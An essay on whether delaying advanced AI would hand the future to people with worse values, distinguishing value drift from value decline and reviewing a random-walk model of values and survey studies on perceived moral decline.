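# Mistaking value drift for value decline when judging future generations

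## What is claimed when a delay is said to hand the future to worse values

Some people want to delay by years or decades the development of advanced artificial intelligence, meaning AI able to outperform humans at nearly everything. They argue mostly from safety. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a forum post that opposes delay, attributes two claims to them. The first is that losing the whole future would be so bad that even a small reduction in that risk matters more than reaching a good future sooner. The second is that slower development leaves time for the research and regulation that would reduce the risk. Critics usually reply that people alive today would lose out, above all on medical advances that would come too late for them.

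A different reply concerns moral values. Those who make it expect the people in charge at the end of a delay to care about worse things than the people in charge now, and they fear that AI could make the difference permanent. Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI may allow whoever holds power when it arrives to fix their values in place for a very long time.
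2. A delay changes who holds power when it arrives.
3. The values of those later people would be worse than the values of the people who hold power today.
4. Therefore a delay has a cost, and the cost lasts for as long as the values stay fixed.

The first premise is only that AI may allow values to become fixed, so the conclusion is about an expected loss, meaning the loss if values do become fixed, discounted by the chance that they never do. Someone can accept the whole argument and still favour delay because they think the added safety is worth more than that loss.

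### Drift, decline, replacement and lock-in

Value drift is change over time in what people or societies ultimately care about, whether or not the change is an improvement. An example is someone who cared most about their band at twenty and cares most about their two children at forty. *Value drift*, a topic entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, acknowledges that such change can be desirable, since people may grow wiser. It then asks the reader to imagine meeting a future self from the opposite end of the political spectrum. Some people would want to prevent that change, but the future self might be just as appalled by their earlier views.

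Value decline is narrower than value drift. It is a change in values that makes them worse by a standard someone has stated and defended. Without such a standard, the change is only drift. Suppose the founders of a charity wrote that it exists to feed the poor of the parish, and fifty years later its committee cares mainly about the annual dinner. Anyone who takes the founders' purpose as the standard, and can say why it is the right one, may call this a decline.

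Generational replacement is the change in a population's average values that occurs as older people die and younger people take their place. For example, a tennis club can lose its attachment to white clothing over thirty years even if no member changes their mind about it.

Lock-in occurs when the values of those in power at one moment become fixed for a very long time. A landowner attempts this on a small scale by leaving a field to the village on condition that cricket is the only game ever played there. Courts can often change the terms of such a bequest once they have become absurd. The fear about AI is that it could lock in values that no higher authority would be able to change.

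### Where the premises come from

The argument appears mainly in forum exchanges, where people usually put forward one or two of the premises at a time, often in passing. Lock-in is the premise with the most developed defence. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's claim that advanced AI could let those in power "lock in their values indefinitely". Rulers die, and their heirs and officials have ideas of their own, but software can be copied with high fidelity, so an AI system with a ruler's aims could outlast any machine it ran on and still be pursuing those aims centuries later. *Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought, the research centre where MacAskill works, includes a section on lock-in in an essay on persistent path-dependence.

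Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, points out on the Effective Altruism Forum, however, that no generation so far has really chosen the future. Nobody decided that farming would displace hunting and gathering, or that slavery would become common. Garfinkel expects this to continue for as long as groups compete strongly or customs change at random. In his view, a generation could take control only by coordinating strongly and then locking things in. Another forum participant thinks the more radical forms of lock-in are unlikely, because they doubt that any group could hold power for so long without changing or decaying, but suspects that another century of technical safety research would make lock-in somewhat more likely. If that is right, a delay affects both the chance of lock-in and whose values get locked in, and the four-line argument leaves out the first effect.

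A delay almost certainly changes who holds power, but how much depends on its length. Over five years, elections and boardroom changes will matter more than deaths. Over fifty, generational replacement will have removed nearly everyone now in charge. But generational replacement concerns a population's average values, whereas lock-in would fix the values of whoever is in power, who may differ greatly from the average. A survey of what today's twenty-year-olds care about is therefore rather weak evidence of what a government or an AI company would lock in forty years from now.

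The premise that later values would be worse has weaker and stronger versions. In one forum discussion, a participant hypothesized that letting everyone now alive die and putting future generations in control is not a reliable way to reach the values people would hold under ideal conditions. This modest claim is quite possibly true, but it does not establish that later values would be worse, because an unreliable process may leave values no better or worse on average. It would establish that only if today's people were going to reach better values through reflection and their successors were not. A bolder claim from the same discussions is that along any one dimension, values can get worse in many more ways than they can get better. A fair reply, also made there, is that each of the bad ways may be much less likely than the good ones, at least where reflection and reason have some influence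 on the outcome.

### Moral fervour during a delay

A more specific version of the worry dates from a 2019 exchange on a forum for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. The exchange concerned the Long Reflection, a proposal that humanity, once reasonably safe from catastrophe, should work out what is worth doing before it does anything irreversible on a large scale. *Long reflection*, another entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's guide, records the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that this might take "centuries (or more)".

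The writer who opened the exchange had once assumed that humanity could take centuries or even millennia to build a superintelligent AI if it had strong global coordination or a stable world government. Recent cultural change in the United States had shaken that assumption. The writer had pictured philosophers gradually converging on moral truth, but moral change now looked more like the product of virtue signalling, the display of moral commitments to gain standing. Such signalling can reinforce itself and lead in directions nobody foresaw. The writer's father had lived through China's Cultural Revolution and used to warn of the next one. The writer had once thought it crazy to worry about that in the West, but no longer thought so.

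A respondent thought moral change more predictable than this, arguing that societies turn against slavery, torture and racism as they grow richer, and that an upheaval like the Cultural Revolution is a temporary departure from the trend. The first writer objected that Russia and China had adopted communism while extremely poor. The first writer also argued that, even if the long-run trend is good and every fervour fades, a society going through one would be strongly tempted to abandon the delay and build superintelligence at once, accepting more safety risk in order to lock in its current values. The respondent conceded that this was plausible and important, but doubted that anything like the Long Reflection would ever happen. The first writer added that technologies invented during the wait might keep a fervour from fading at all.

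The argument now requires only that, at some point in a long delay, a movement with bad values becomes strong enough to end it. Later values need not be worse on average, or even at the planned end of the delay. A longer delay gives such a movement more chances to arise. The timing of lock-in would also not be random, since the people most eager to lock in their values are the most likely to act. But the exchange lacks a comparison with the present. Such a movement could just as well be under way if AI arrives without any delay, and a person who thinks recent politics has already gone wrong has some reason to think it would be.

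Dai, who opened the exchange, did not conclude at the time that delay was a mistake, and thought the Long Reflection might still be worth pushing for because the other options looked so poor. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) argues that humans are currently too flawed to build very powerful AI and need a long process of repair first. In the discussion below the piece, Dai grants that this process could go wrong early and lock in a wrong outcome, or that people could end it too soon out of collective overconfidence. Ord replies that such traps should develop slowly enough for people to learn about and avoid them, and cites some three thousand years of moral progress without any formal plan. The Cultural Revolution is a problem for the first point, since it engulfed China within months of its launch in 1966, but less so for the second, since it ended. It is still disputed whether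 such a fervour would also end if superintelligence were within reach.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill also recommends slowing the intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, because human decision-making and institutions would not speed up to match. So two of the people who did most to raise concern about lock-in see it as a risk to manage while humanity takes its time.

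### New beliefs, new means and new ends

"A change of values" can mean that people form new beliefs about facts, find new means to ends they already had, or acquire new ends. Value drift in the strict sense is a change of ends.

New means to an old end are usually the easiest change to recognise. A family whose members once wrote home every Sunday and now send a photograph most evenings still cares about staying close. Whole societies are harder to interpret. Garfinkel argues that the changes in values that came with farming followed technology and the economy to a significant degree, and that people becoming less egalitarian or more favourable to slavery did not really drive the upheavals. A critic replied that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in southern China for centuries, despite fairly similar climates and crops. Garfinkel accepted that such cultural variation can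 matter and can last, but held that technology has counted for more over longer spans. If that is right, anyone who predicts the values of 2070 is also predicting its technology.

A change in beliefs is the change most easily mistaken for a change in ends. For example, a grandmother who smacked her children may see that her son won't smack his and conclude that his generation has stopped caring whether children grow up decent. He cares as much as she ever did, but he believes smacking makes children aggressive, while she believes it teaches them self-control. To find out what divides them, we can ask what each would do if they accepted the other's belief. If she would not have smacked her children, and he would reluctantly start smacking his, they share their ends and disagree about child psychology. If he would refuse to hit a child even when certain that it worked, she has noticed a real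 difference in their ends as well as their beliefs.

One forum participant proposes a general form of this test, which splits value drift into changes in people's beliefs and changes in the mapping from possible beliefs to the values they imply. In the first version of the family quarrel, mother and son share a mapping but have different beliefs.

The test is much harder to apply to a whole generation than to a relative. A comment on *The EA movement's values are drifting* notes that behaviour alone cannot separate values from probabilities, even in ideally rational agents. A person who thinks a harm twice as likely as you do, and minds it half as much, will take the same precautions. So if the young do something their grandparents would not have done, or vote for it, we still can't tell which of the three changes has occurred, or whether any of them has. *Considerations on interaction between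 AI and expected value of the future* lists among its grounds for pessimism that marketing, persuasion and the creation of addiction keep getting better, so that people's actions depart from what would serve their own "true" values. An outsider could mistake that for a change of ends.

The distinction matters for delay because evidence can resolve factual disagreements, and a later generation will ordinarily have more of it. If the values that seem worse rest on different factual beliefs, the later generation may be right. But an organisation with an official line could build AI that gives near-zero probability to unwelcome conclusions whatever the evidence, and lock-in would then preserve factual errors too.

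### The premise that needs a standard

People with opposed moral views could in principle agree on whether AI makes lock-in possible, which depends on technology and power, and on whether a delay changes who is in charge, which depends on elections, successions and deaths. With enough good surveys, they could also agree on how the ends of people in 2070 will differ from ours. But agreeing on all this would not settle whether those ends are worse.

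*A model of value drift* is a forum post that presents a formal model of when a society should settle a question for good. The model adds up dissatisfaction with a decision across all generations and treats every generation's perspective as equally valid. Other things being equal, it favours deciding later because knowledge accumulates, but an earlier decision may be better if preferences swing widely in the near term and converge afterwards. Value drift alone can therefore make waiting worse, because the decision may suit the people who live under it poorly, but this does not support the claim that the later deciders have worse values.

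Garfinkel makes the related point in a footnote that missing the chance to take control of the future is bad only if the generation that had the chance would have chosen something better than what happens by default. Calling an outcome "better" requires a standard, and the first one that comes to mind is the speaker's own. When a commenter on *The standard case for delaying AI* objected that a future run by AI would be worse "by our lights", the author asked whose lights were meant: one person's, the present generation's or those of humanity across its whole history. The same question arises when we judge our grandchildren's values.

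A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggested tying future choices to the values of humanity as of 2026, reasoning that if nearly everyone later held values that people in 2026 would hate, some all-consuming ideology had probably taken over society. The commenter then noticed that past civilisations doing the same would probably have locked in the obedience of wives to husbands, and admitted that the idea needed work. Dai describes a wrong destination as one that is wrong according to "true normativity or actually competent reflection". This is a standard other than present opinion, but it comes with no method for telling whether a given generation has moved towards it or away from it. Someone who says that a delay would hand the future to worse values needs to give a standard of that sort, a way of applying it, and a reason for people who do not already share the speaker's values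 to accept it.

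## Why judging by one's own values makes any change look like decline

A speaker who judges by their own values will see decline in almost any future where values have changed at all. A simple model that treats disagreement as distance shows how this happens.

### Values as points

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, imagines twenty-six scales, A to Z, each running from −1 to +1, on which cultures can differ. One society might put racial equality at +0.8 and sexual purity at +0.4, while another puts racial equality at −0.3 and treats purity as a matter of taste, at 0. Each society is a point in a space of twenty-six dimensions, and the distance between two points measures how far the two societies disagree. If these two agree about everything else, they are √(1.1² + 0.4²), or about 1.17, apart.

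Suppose a judge scores societies by how far their values are from those of the judge's own society, with the score equal to minus the distance. The judge's own society scores 0 and every other society scores less. The direction of the difference doesn't matter, so a judge who puts racial equality at +0.8 will rate a society at +0.9 as badly as one at +0.7. The judge will therefore record any change in values as a loss. Schwitzgebel imagines a sceptic who makes much the same point about the past. The sceptic says it is close to "an analytic truth", one that follows from the meanings of the words, that people who accept the moral views of their time will think those views more correct than earlier ones.

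### Sixteen generations of random steps

Schwitzgebel's sceptic has a theory to go with this, on which values shift at random and there is no moral progress at all. To see how such a history would look to the people living in it, let each generation move one unit away from its parents in a random direction, whatever direction earlier generations took. Call the founders generation 0. The distance D between the founders and generation n then satisfies

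D² = n + 2 × (the sum, over every pair of steps, of the product of the two steps)

The expected squared distance after n steps is n, because each step has a squared length of 1 and the dot products between different steps average zero. A dot product is positive when two steps point roughly the same way and negative when they point roughly opposite ways, and these cancel on average because the directions are independent. The typical distance is therefore √n, which is 4 after 16 generations.

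| Generation | Typical distance from generation 0 | Typical distance from generation 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 |

Judging by their own values, founders who could see all their descendants would find a steady decline, while generation 16, looking back, would find steady progress leading up to itself. Nothing has improved or declined, because the model so far includes no measure of better or worse.

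Individual walks vary around the average. If there were only one scale, values would often wander back to where they began, but with twenty-six, about two walks in three end between 3.4 and 4.5 units from the start, so most founders would see something like the table. (Schwitzgebel's scales also have ends, so the distance would eventually stop growing and the decline the founders see would level off.) The first step takes values a whole unit away from the founders' own, while the sixteenth adds only about 0.13 on average, so the founders see the sharpest fall between themselves and their own children.

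### How a real decline could hide in the same verdicts

So far the founders are wrong. But suppose that values also have a quality that every generation recognises, such as restraint from cruelty. Each judge now scores a generation by its quality minus its distance from the judge. If quality changes by a fixed amount g per generation, the founders score the change from themselves to generation 16 as 16g − 4, while generation 16 scores the same change as 16g + 4.

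| Change in quality per generation | Real change over 16 generations | Founders' verdict | Generation 16's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −4.8 | −8.8 | −0.8 |
| −0.1 | −1.6 | −5.6 | +2.4 |
| 0 | 0 | −4.0 | +4.0 |
| +0.1 | +1.6 | −2.4 | +5.6 |
| +0.3 | +4.8 | +0.8 | +8.8 |

In the second row, the founders rightly see a decline, though most of the loss they see is only distance from their own values. Their descendants see progress, even though they are losing something they themselves care about. In the fourth row, values improve, but the founders still see decline. Quality has to rise by more than a quarter of a unit per generation before the founders notice an improvement, and fall by more than that before generation 16 notices a decline.

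The two verdicts always average to 16g, the real change, since the distances cancel. No one could do this calculation for actual generations, because they may mind distance to different degrees and usually disagree about what counts as quality. But the result suggests that two generations' verdicts are more informative together than either is alone.

### When two generations judge each other

Asking only which of two sets of values each generation prefers gives four possible combinations. We devised this classification ourselves. No study supports it, and it offers hints at best.

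Each generation may prefer its own values. This happens when values only drift, and also when they decline or improve too little to outweigh the distance between the two generations' values, so it is not evidence of decline or improvement. People show the same pattern in much smaller matters. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had far more reliable service than others. Offered six combinations of reliability and price, 60.2% of the customers with reliable service chose what they already had, and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among the customers with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the other group's more reliable service. Anyone who had interviewed only one group would have concluded that the other group's combination of price and reliability was worse.

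If both generations prefer the earlier values, there is some reason to suspect a real decline. The later generation is ranking its own values second, and the distance between the two sets of values can't explain that. But the later generation has to know what the earlier people were like, and Schwitzgebel mentions the recurring habit of complaining that the young fall short of a partly imaginary past.

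Both generations may instead prefer the later values, which suggests improvement for the same reason. This is usually hard to establish because the earlier generation is dead, so someone has to work out what its members would have said, for instance whether anyone could have persuaded Aristotle to stop defending slavery.

The last combination, in which each generation prefers the other's values, is impossible in the model above, but it can happen if people's ideals differ from the values their society lives by. For example, a dutiful generation might long for freedom, and the free generation after it might long for duty. Each may have given up something worth having, or each may see only the other's good side. The two verdicts don't show a decline in either case.

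In the dispute about delay, people alive today can say what they think of the values they expect in 2070, but nobody from 2070 can reply. If people today judge those values by how similar they are to their own, they will disapprove whether the later values are much worse, merely different, or somewhat better.

### Showing a direction

Believers in moral progress face the same difficulty when they judge the past. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whither Moral Progress?*, discusses this through two characters from an earlier dialogue. Obert argues for progress by citing free speech, democracy and the end of slavery. Subhan answers that someone who measures progress only by difference from the present would also find it in a random walk. Yudkowsky compares the error to studying a chart on which the gap between past and present shrinks each year, and predicting that the future will be even less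 different from the present than the present is. Obert's side has to show that moral change has a direction and explain how people come to hold an ideal they did not hold before.

Defining progress as more of some good thing doesn't meet the challenge. If progress just means people helping each other more, a world in which everyone helps all the time is perfect by definition. Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy's remark that such a life would resemble ants following one another in a circle. If progress just means more democracy, the definition doesn't explain how people with no notion of democracy as a good thing came to see it as good.

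A commenter on Yudkowsky's piece proposed a test: take moral judgements that began changing early in history and count how often they have reversed, since a random walk should reverse more often than a process with a direction. The idea is sound, but the test is weak. Suppose a value is equally likely to move up or down each generation. Over sixteen generations it has fifteen chances to change direction and will do so 7.5 times on average. If each step instead has a 70% chance of going up, the average drops only to 6.3. Luck alone shifts the count by about two either way, so a researcher would need many values, or many cultures, to distinguish a random walk from a process with a direction.

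Schwitzgebel would compare how values change in many cultures to tell moral progress from a random walk. If societies slowly approach a moral truth, cultures near certain values should stay near them, and cultures far away should move closer over the centuries. If values follow a random walk, no value should be hard to leave, and trends should run one way in some cultures and the opposite way in others. A commenter pointed out that a random walk with momentum, in which each step tends to continue in the direction of the last, would look like a moral arc even though chance had picked its direction. Schwitzgebel agreed, and said this was a reason to look for opposite trends between cultures more than within them.

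Evidence that values have changed in a consistent direction would refute the random walk, but it wouldn't show whether later values are better or worse. Schwitzgebel credits Francois Kammerer with the suggestion that capitalism might simply be winning, which would give history a direction without making it moral progress. One of Yudkowsky's commenters thought that technology had so far pushed morals in roughly the direction we now approve of, but might later push them elsewhere, and that slavery could return if someone invented perfect mind control.

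### Progress in some values and drift in others

One writer on an AI alignment forum argues that progress and drift are both happening, in separate parts of morality. In this view, the progress is mainly better treatment of people who used to be treated badly, as in the decline of slavery and racism. The writer thinks almost everyone in history would have agreed that it is better to free a slave if the slave would benefit and nobody else would lose. Defenders of slavery mostly had to claim that some people were better off enslaved, which was nearly always false, or that the benefits to others made up for the harm to the slaves.

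Values drift on matters such as how much time people owe their second cousins, whether to avenge an insult in person or leave it to the courts, and how to balance honesty and tact. People of the past would find much of modern life shameful in these respects. The writer sees no reason to think that the balance has been improving, and expects our descendants' values to drift away from ours too.

The writer called this second kind of change degeneration. Another participant objected that if these values only drift, moving away from ours makes them different but no worse. The reply was that degeneration here meant precisely people's values moving away from our own. Under that definition, degeneration is the same thing the distance score measures, although the word sounds harsher.

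The examples of progress also drew an objection. Abolition took away things that some people cared about. Slaveholders lost something when slavery ended, and some white Southerners who owned no slaves valued the racial hierarchy for its own sake. Calling abolition progress requires giving the slave's interests the same weight as the master's and refusing to count the wish to dominate as a reason for domination. But a person can state these principles and argue for them. Nobody in the exchange offered anything comparable to show that people who see less of their cousins have got worse.

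Some changes fall between the two kinds because one value grows at the expense of another. A blog essay, *Is there such a thing as moral progress?* (2019), follows the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams in holding that we can measure progress only relative to a particular concept, such as equality or freedom. The essay's difficult example is sexual morality, where liberty could expand only as purity declined, so the same change was progress by one standard and decline by the other. Unless people agree on how to rank the two, there may be no overall verdict. The essay also reports the philosopher Patrick Stokes's worry that the next moral revolution may discard the concepts we use to measure progress today. Stokes answers that a few basic moral demands do not change, above all the demand to take account of other people's needs. Anyone who accepts that answer has a standard by which their own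 generation could fall short.

### Why the gladness of successors proves nothing

Asking later people whether they are glad of their values does not settle whether those values are a decline. Hanson has appealed to this kind of gladness, arguing that we are surely glad the ancient Greeks did not steer the future towards people more like themselves, and so we should be slow to steer it ourselves. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, replies that almost anyone will be glad that the process which created them did not aim at people with different values. If we mistakenly brought about a future full of beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad that we had not interfered. In the distance model, this gladness only reflects the fact that every generation gives itself the top score. Carlsmith thinks we should first ask whether the earlier people would be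 glad on reflection, and knowing how the later people feel does not answer that.

Expecting to be glad about a choice can be a poor guide to making it, even when the gladness would be reasonable. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes a person who doesn't mind being lazy, likes to challenge authority, and is considering joining the army reserves in peacetime. Service would make this person tougher and more respectful of authority, and would also make them value those traits. They can predict that they would be glad they joined, but Harman denies that this gives them a reason to join.

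Harman's clearest case is a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. She knows that she would love the child and would not wish it away, and she would be right not to. She should still wait, and if she does, she will probably have a different child later and be just as glad of that one. On Harman's account, what we can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom we love and who we have become, so a preference can be reasonable after a choice without having been reasonable at the time. In more ordinary cases, expecting to be glad of a choice can be evidence that it is good. Someone who is choosing between watching a film and finishing a paper, and who knows they will be glad tomorrow to have worked, has learned something about which choice is better. The girl's gladness would not be evidence of this kind, because it would come from loving a child who did not exist when she chose.

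If our grandchildren's approval of their own values is no evidence that those values are good, for the reasons Carlsmith gives, then our disapproval is no better as evidence that they are bad. This holds at least where both judgments come from scoring values by their distance from the judge's own.

### Is it a bias at all?

Judging by one's own values is not in itself an error, since nobody can judge by values they don't hold. Doctors today assess bloodletting by today's medicine, and no one calls that circular. The comparison is limited, because patients recover or die whatever their doctors believe, and morality has no test that is so widely accepted. Still, it shows that the mistake must involve more than using a present standard.

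Difference can also be a good reason for alarm. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, who likes murdering people. If Bob is about to gain power, it is reasonable to fear the way he differs from us. Carlsmith also considers that future people's values might drift until the world they make is worthless from our point of view, even once we fully understand it. In that case, anyone who cares whether the future has value has a reason to want some influence over it, though Carlsmith is uncomfortable about exerting that sort of control.

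A value doesn't lose its worth because it began by accident. Every value has causes, most of which could have gone otherwise, so if an accidental origin discredited a value, it would discredit all values, including those our descendants will hold. Someone who hates cruelty only because of a dog they happened to own as a child has no reason to stop hating it when they learn this. The random walk doesn't show that anyone's values are worthless, but it does remove one kind of evidence that they are better than other people's.

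The tendency to prefer one's own time also has exceptions, because people can hold ideals that others meet better than they do. Yudkowsky is unsure about the moral status of chimpanzees and finds it easy to imagine a future civilisation that regards them as people and condemns us for how we treated them. A Quaker in the 1750s who thought slavery was a sin would have preferred our laws on it to those of colonial Pennsylvania. To allow for such people, the model needs to measure distance from a judge's ideals instead of from the values of the judge's society. Another generation can then rank above the judge's own. People who complain about the young are also an exception, since they rank an earlier generation above the one they live in.

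Bostrom and Ord offer a way to look for bias in a particular judgement. They define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Many people think it would be bad to raise human intelligence, even by safe means, and most of them would presumably think it bad to lower it too. If so, they need to explain why the present level happens to be the best. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong entry *Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord argue that only a few positions on a long scale can be local optima, points from which a small move either way makes things worse, so it would be surprising if we were already at one. They add that people can often give such an explanation.

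We can ask the same question about values. Someone who fears that their grandchildren will respect authority too little can ask whether it would be better if they respected it more than we do. If that would be worse too, our own level of respect must be about right, and that coincidence needs explaining. With values, we can always explain it by saying that people adjust their values until they think them right, so they rank their own highest. This is true, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept the ranking. A test that the judge's present values pass by construction is a circular standard.

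### What exactly the mistake is

*Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), divides the problem of moral progress into deciding what the criteria for progress are and then finding out whether events have met them. Judging decline requires the same two steps. People with presentist bias treat the values of their own time as the standard, so they use difference from those values both as the criterion for decline and as the evidence that later people have declined.

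So the mistake is to infer that values have got worse because they are far from ours, with closeness to us as the only standard. The conclusion may be true, as it was for the founders in the second row of the table, but the same reasoning would have led to it even if it were false.

One way to catch the mistake is to ask whether the standard could ever rank a later generation above ours. Suppose someone says that people in 2070 will be worse because they will care less about animal suffering, and can explain why that suffering matters. Our generation does badly by this standard and a later one could easily do better, so the claim is open to argument and evidence. Someone who says only that people in 2070 will no longer care about what we care about has described value drift but has not given a reason to call it decline.

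## Whether people perceive moral decline that has not happened

Someone judging a younger generation can apply a sound standard and still get the facts wrong. People who complain about the young usually accuse them of being rude, dishonest or unkind, which earlier generations also considered faults. The complaint therefore doesn't have to rest on a circular standard, and it could be true. But psychologists have collected evidence that people would make it whether or not it was true.

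### Who sees decline in the young, and in what

Complaints about the young go back to at least 624 BCE, according to Protzko and Schooler (2019) in *Kids these days*. They think it very unlikely that young people have been deteriorating steadily since then. The complaints could instead come from many separate declines, with recoveries in between. Protzko and Schooler asked American adults to compare children today with children in the participants' own youth. In each of their first three studies, they also measured how much of the trait being judged the participants had themselves.

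| Trait of children | Participants | Average answer | Who saw the most decline | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for elders | 1,824 | Less than before | People with authoritarian views | 0.27 |
| Intelligence | 134 | No change | People who did well on a vocabulary test | 0.17 |
| Enjoyment of reading | 1,500 | Less than before | People who recognised the most authors' names | 0.23 |

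The last column gives standardised regression coefficients, which, like correlations, are 0 when there is no link.

The result for intelligence counts most against the people who see decline. Intelligence test scores had been rising in the United States for decades, so the participants with the best vocabularies were more likely to be wrong about the trend. But this study was the smallest, and its result only just reached statistical significance.

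People saw decline mainly in traits they themselves had a lot of. Authoritarian views did not predict beliefs about children's intelligence, and political conservatism did not predict beliefs about children's reading, so general pessimism doesn't explain the pattern.

The pattern looks weaker in later work. In *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?*, Protzko and Schooler (2022) asked 1,264 Americans about ten traits in children, including moral goodness. Older participants saw more decline in almost all of them, though the evidence for intelligence was unclear. Less entitled people were slightly more likely to think children had become more entitled, as the earlier studies would suggest, but self-sufficient people were not clearly more likely to think children had become less self-sufficient.

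### Remembering other children as like oneself

Protzko and Schooler propose two mechanisms. The first is that people who are good at something notice when others, adults or children, are bad at it. The second is that when people try to remember what children used to be like, they fill the gaps with what they themselves are like now. For example, a keen reader of fifty might see her nephew on his phone and remember her own classmates as loving books, because she loves books now.

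Keen readers may remember their childhood friends as bookish because those friends really were. Protzko and Schooler tested this in a fourth study. People who said they enjoyed reading now tended to remember that their childhood friends had enjoyed it too. But among people who enjoyed reading equally, those who recognised more authors remembered their friends enjoying it less. The researchers conclude that the memories reflect people's image of themselves more than the friends they actually had. That is plausible, although some people may enjoy reading now because they picked up the habit from friends who enjoyed it.

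The fifth study was an experiment, which could settle more than these correlations can. After 1,500 Americans took the author test, the researchers gave them false results, telling some at random that they were among the best-read 15% of the population and the others that they were among the worst-read 15%. If people project themselves onto the past, those told they were poorly read should remember less reading in their childhood, and so see less of a decline since.

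The bad news made people say that they enjoyed reading less, and that they had enjoyed it less as children. It had no detectable effect on how much they remembered their friends enjoying it, and no direct effect on their opinion of children today. In a statistical model, the bad news had an indirect effect on that opinion through people's memories of their own childhood, but its size was only 0.009, compared with 0.23 for the original link between being well read and seeing decline.

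This is weak evidence for the memory mechanism. The theory depends on people projecting themselves onto other children, but the experiment did not change what participants remembered of other children. Participants also gave their opinion of today's children before answering questions about their own childhood, so the opinion could have shaped the memory. Protzko and Schooler acknowledge that the effects were small and that other mechanisms are probably at work.

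They also write that they cannot rule out real declines in some traits. Protzko made a stronger claim in UC Santa Barbara's press release *Kids These Days*, saying that later generations appear to be in decline "even though they're not". The studies mostly show who perceives a decline. Except for intelligence, they don't measure what children were like in the past.

### Seventy years of polls

Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, tried to make that comparison for everyday morality. They first searched polling archives for questions about whether people's morals had changed and found 177, which pollsters had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of these questions, a majority said that morals had got worse. Pollsters had asked another 58 questions of 354,120 people in 59 other countries between 1996 and 2007, and a majority said the same on 86%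 of them.

Poll questions often leave "morals" undefined, so Mastroianni and Gilbert also ran surveys asking Americans how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years. In one survey, 347 people answered on a seven-point scale, and their ratings averaged 5.20 for the year they were born, 4.89 for the year they turned 20 and 4.28 for 2020. Both liberals and conservatives saw a decline, though conservatives saw a larger one. Older people reported the same decline per year of life as younger people, and saw more decline overall only because they were looking back over more years.

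Mastroianni and Gilbert reasoned that if people had become less kind and honest, survey respondents' ratings of the people around them should have fallen over time. They found 107 questions that pollsters had asked Americans repeatedly between 1965 and 2020, with about 4.5 million respondents. Some questions were about general opinions, such as whether most people try to be helpful, and others were about particular events, such as whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead in a queue during the past year. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers. Surveys of 7.4 million people in other countries gave a similar result.

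Mastroianni and Gilbert also cite a review of experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do best together if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. American players cooperated more in 2017 than in 1956, but most people the researchers asked believed that cooperation in such games had fallen.

Complaints of moral decline remain as common as ever. Beauchamp (2026), in *Everyone thinks America is in moral decline. Everyone is wrong*, reports a 2026 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans said the country's moral values were getting worse. In 24 years of Gallup's polling, that share has never been below two-thirds.

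Whether this pessimism has grown is less clear. Mastroianni and Gilbert say that Americans have reported decline at the same rate for as long as pollsters have asked. A blog post, *Bad to worse?* (2026), objects that their 177 results come from more than seventy different questions, so changes in wording could hide a trend. In the post's analysis, answers to one frequently repeated question, about satisfaction with the country's direction on morals and ethics, clearly became more negative. Answers to a second, on whether moral values were getting better or worse, showed no clear trend, though there may have been a drop after 2004. If pessimism has grown, a fixed quirk of memory can't be the whole explanation, and news coverage, politics or people's behaviour must have changed as well.

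### Why the decline seems to start at birth

Mastroianni and Gilbert explain the illusion by combining two known biases. People pay more attention to bad behaviour than to good, and the news supplies plenty of it, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also fade or lose their emotional force faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was. Someone with both biases will see a decline even if nothing has changed.

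If this explanation is right, people should see less decline, or none, among those they know personally, because they mostly hear good things about those people. They should also see less decline over periods they can't remember.

To test the first prediction, 283 Americans compared 2005 with 2020. They thought that people in general had become less moral, but that people they had known throughout had improved by 0.23 points. They still rated the younger people they knew in 2020 as less moral than the older people they had known in 2005, by 0.23 points, compared with a gap of 0.44 for younger and older people in general. The sample calls for some caution because the researchers excluded over 200 of the original 500 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. With everyone included, the overall perceived decline among people in general was no longer statistically significant.

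For the second prediction, 387 Americans rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were in five different years.

| Year that participants rated | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| 40 years before their birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before their birth | 5.14 |
| Year of their birth | 5.13 |
| Year they turned 20 | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

Participants saw no decline before they were born and a substantial one afterwards. They can't all be right about when it began, since a person born in 1955 dates it to 1955 and a person born in 1995 dates it to 1995.

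Biased memory can't explain all of these numbers. Nobody remembers the year of their own birth, let alone the years before it, yet participants rated those years well above the present. Biased exposure could account for that on its own if people think badly of the present and assume that times they know nothing about were ordinary. Mastroianni and Gilbert say that their mechanism could produce the illusion, but that their studies don't show that it does.

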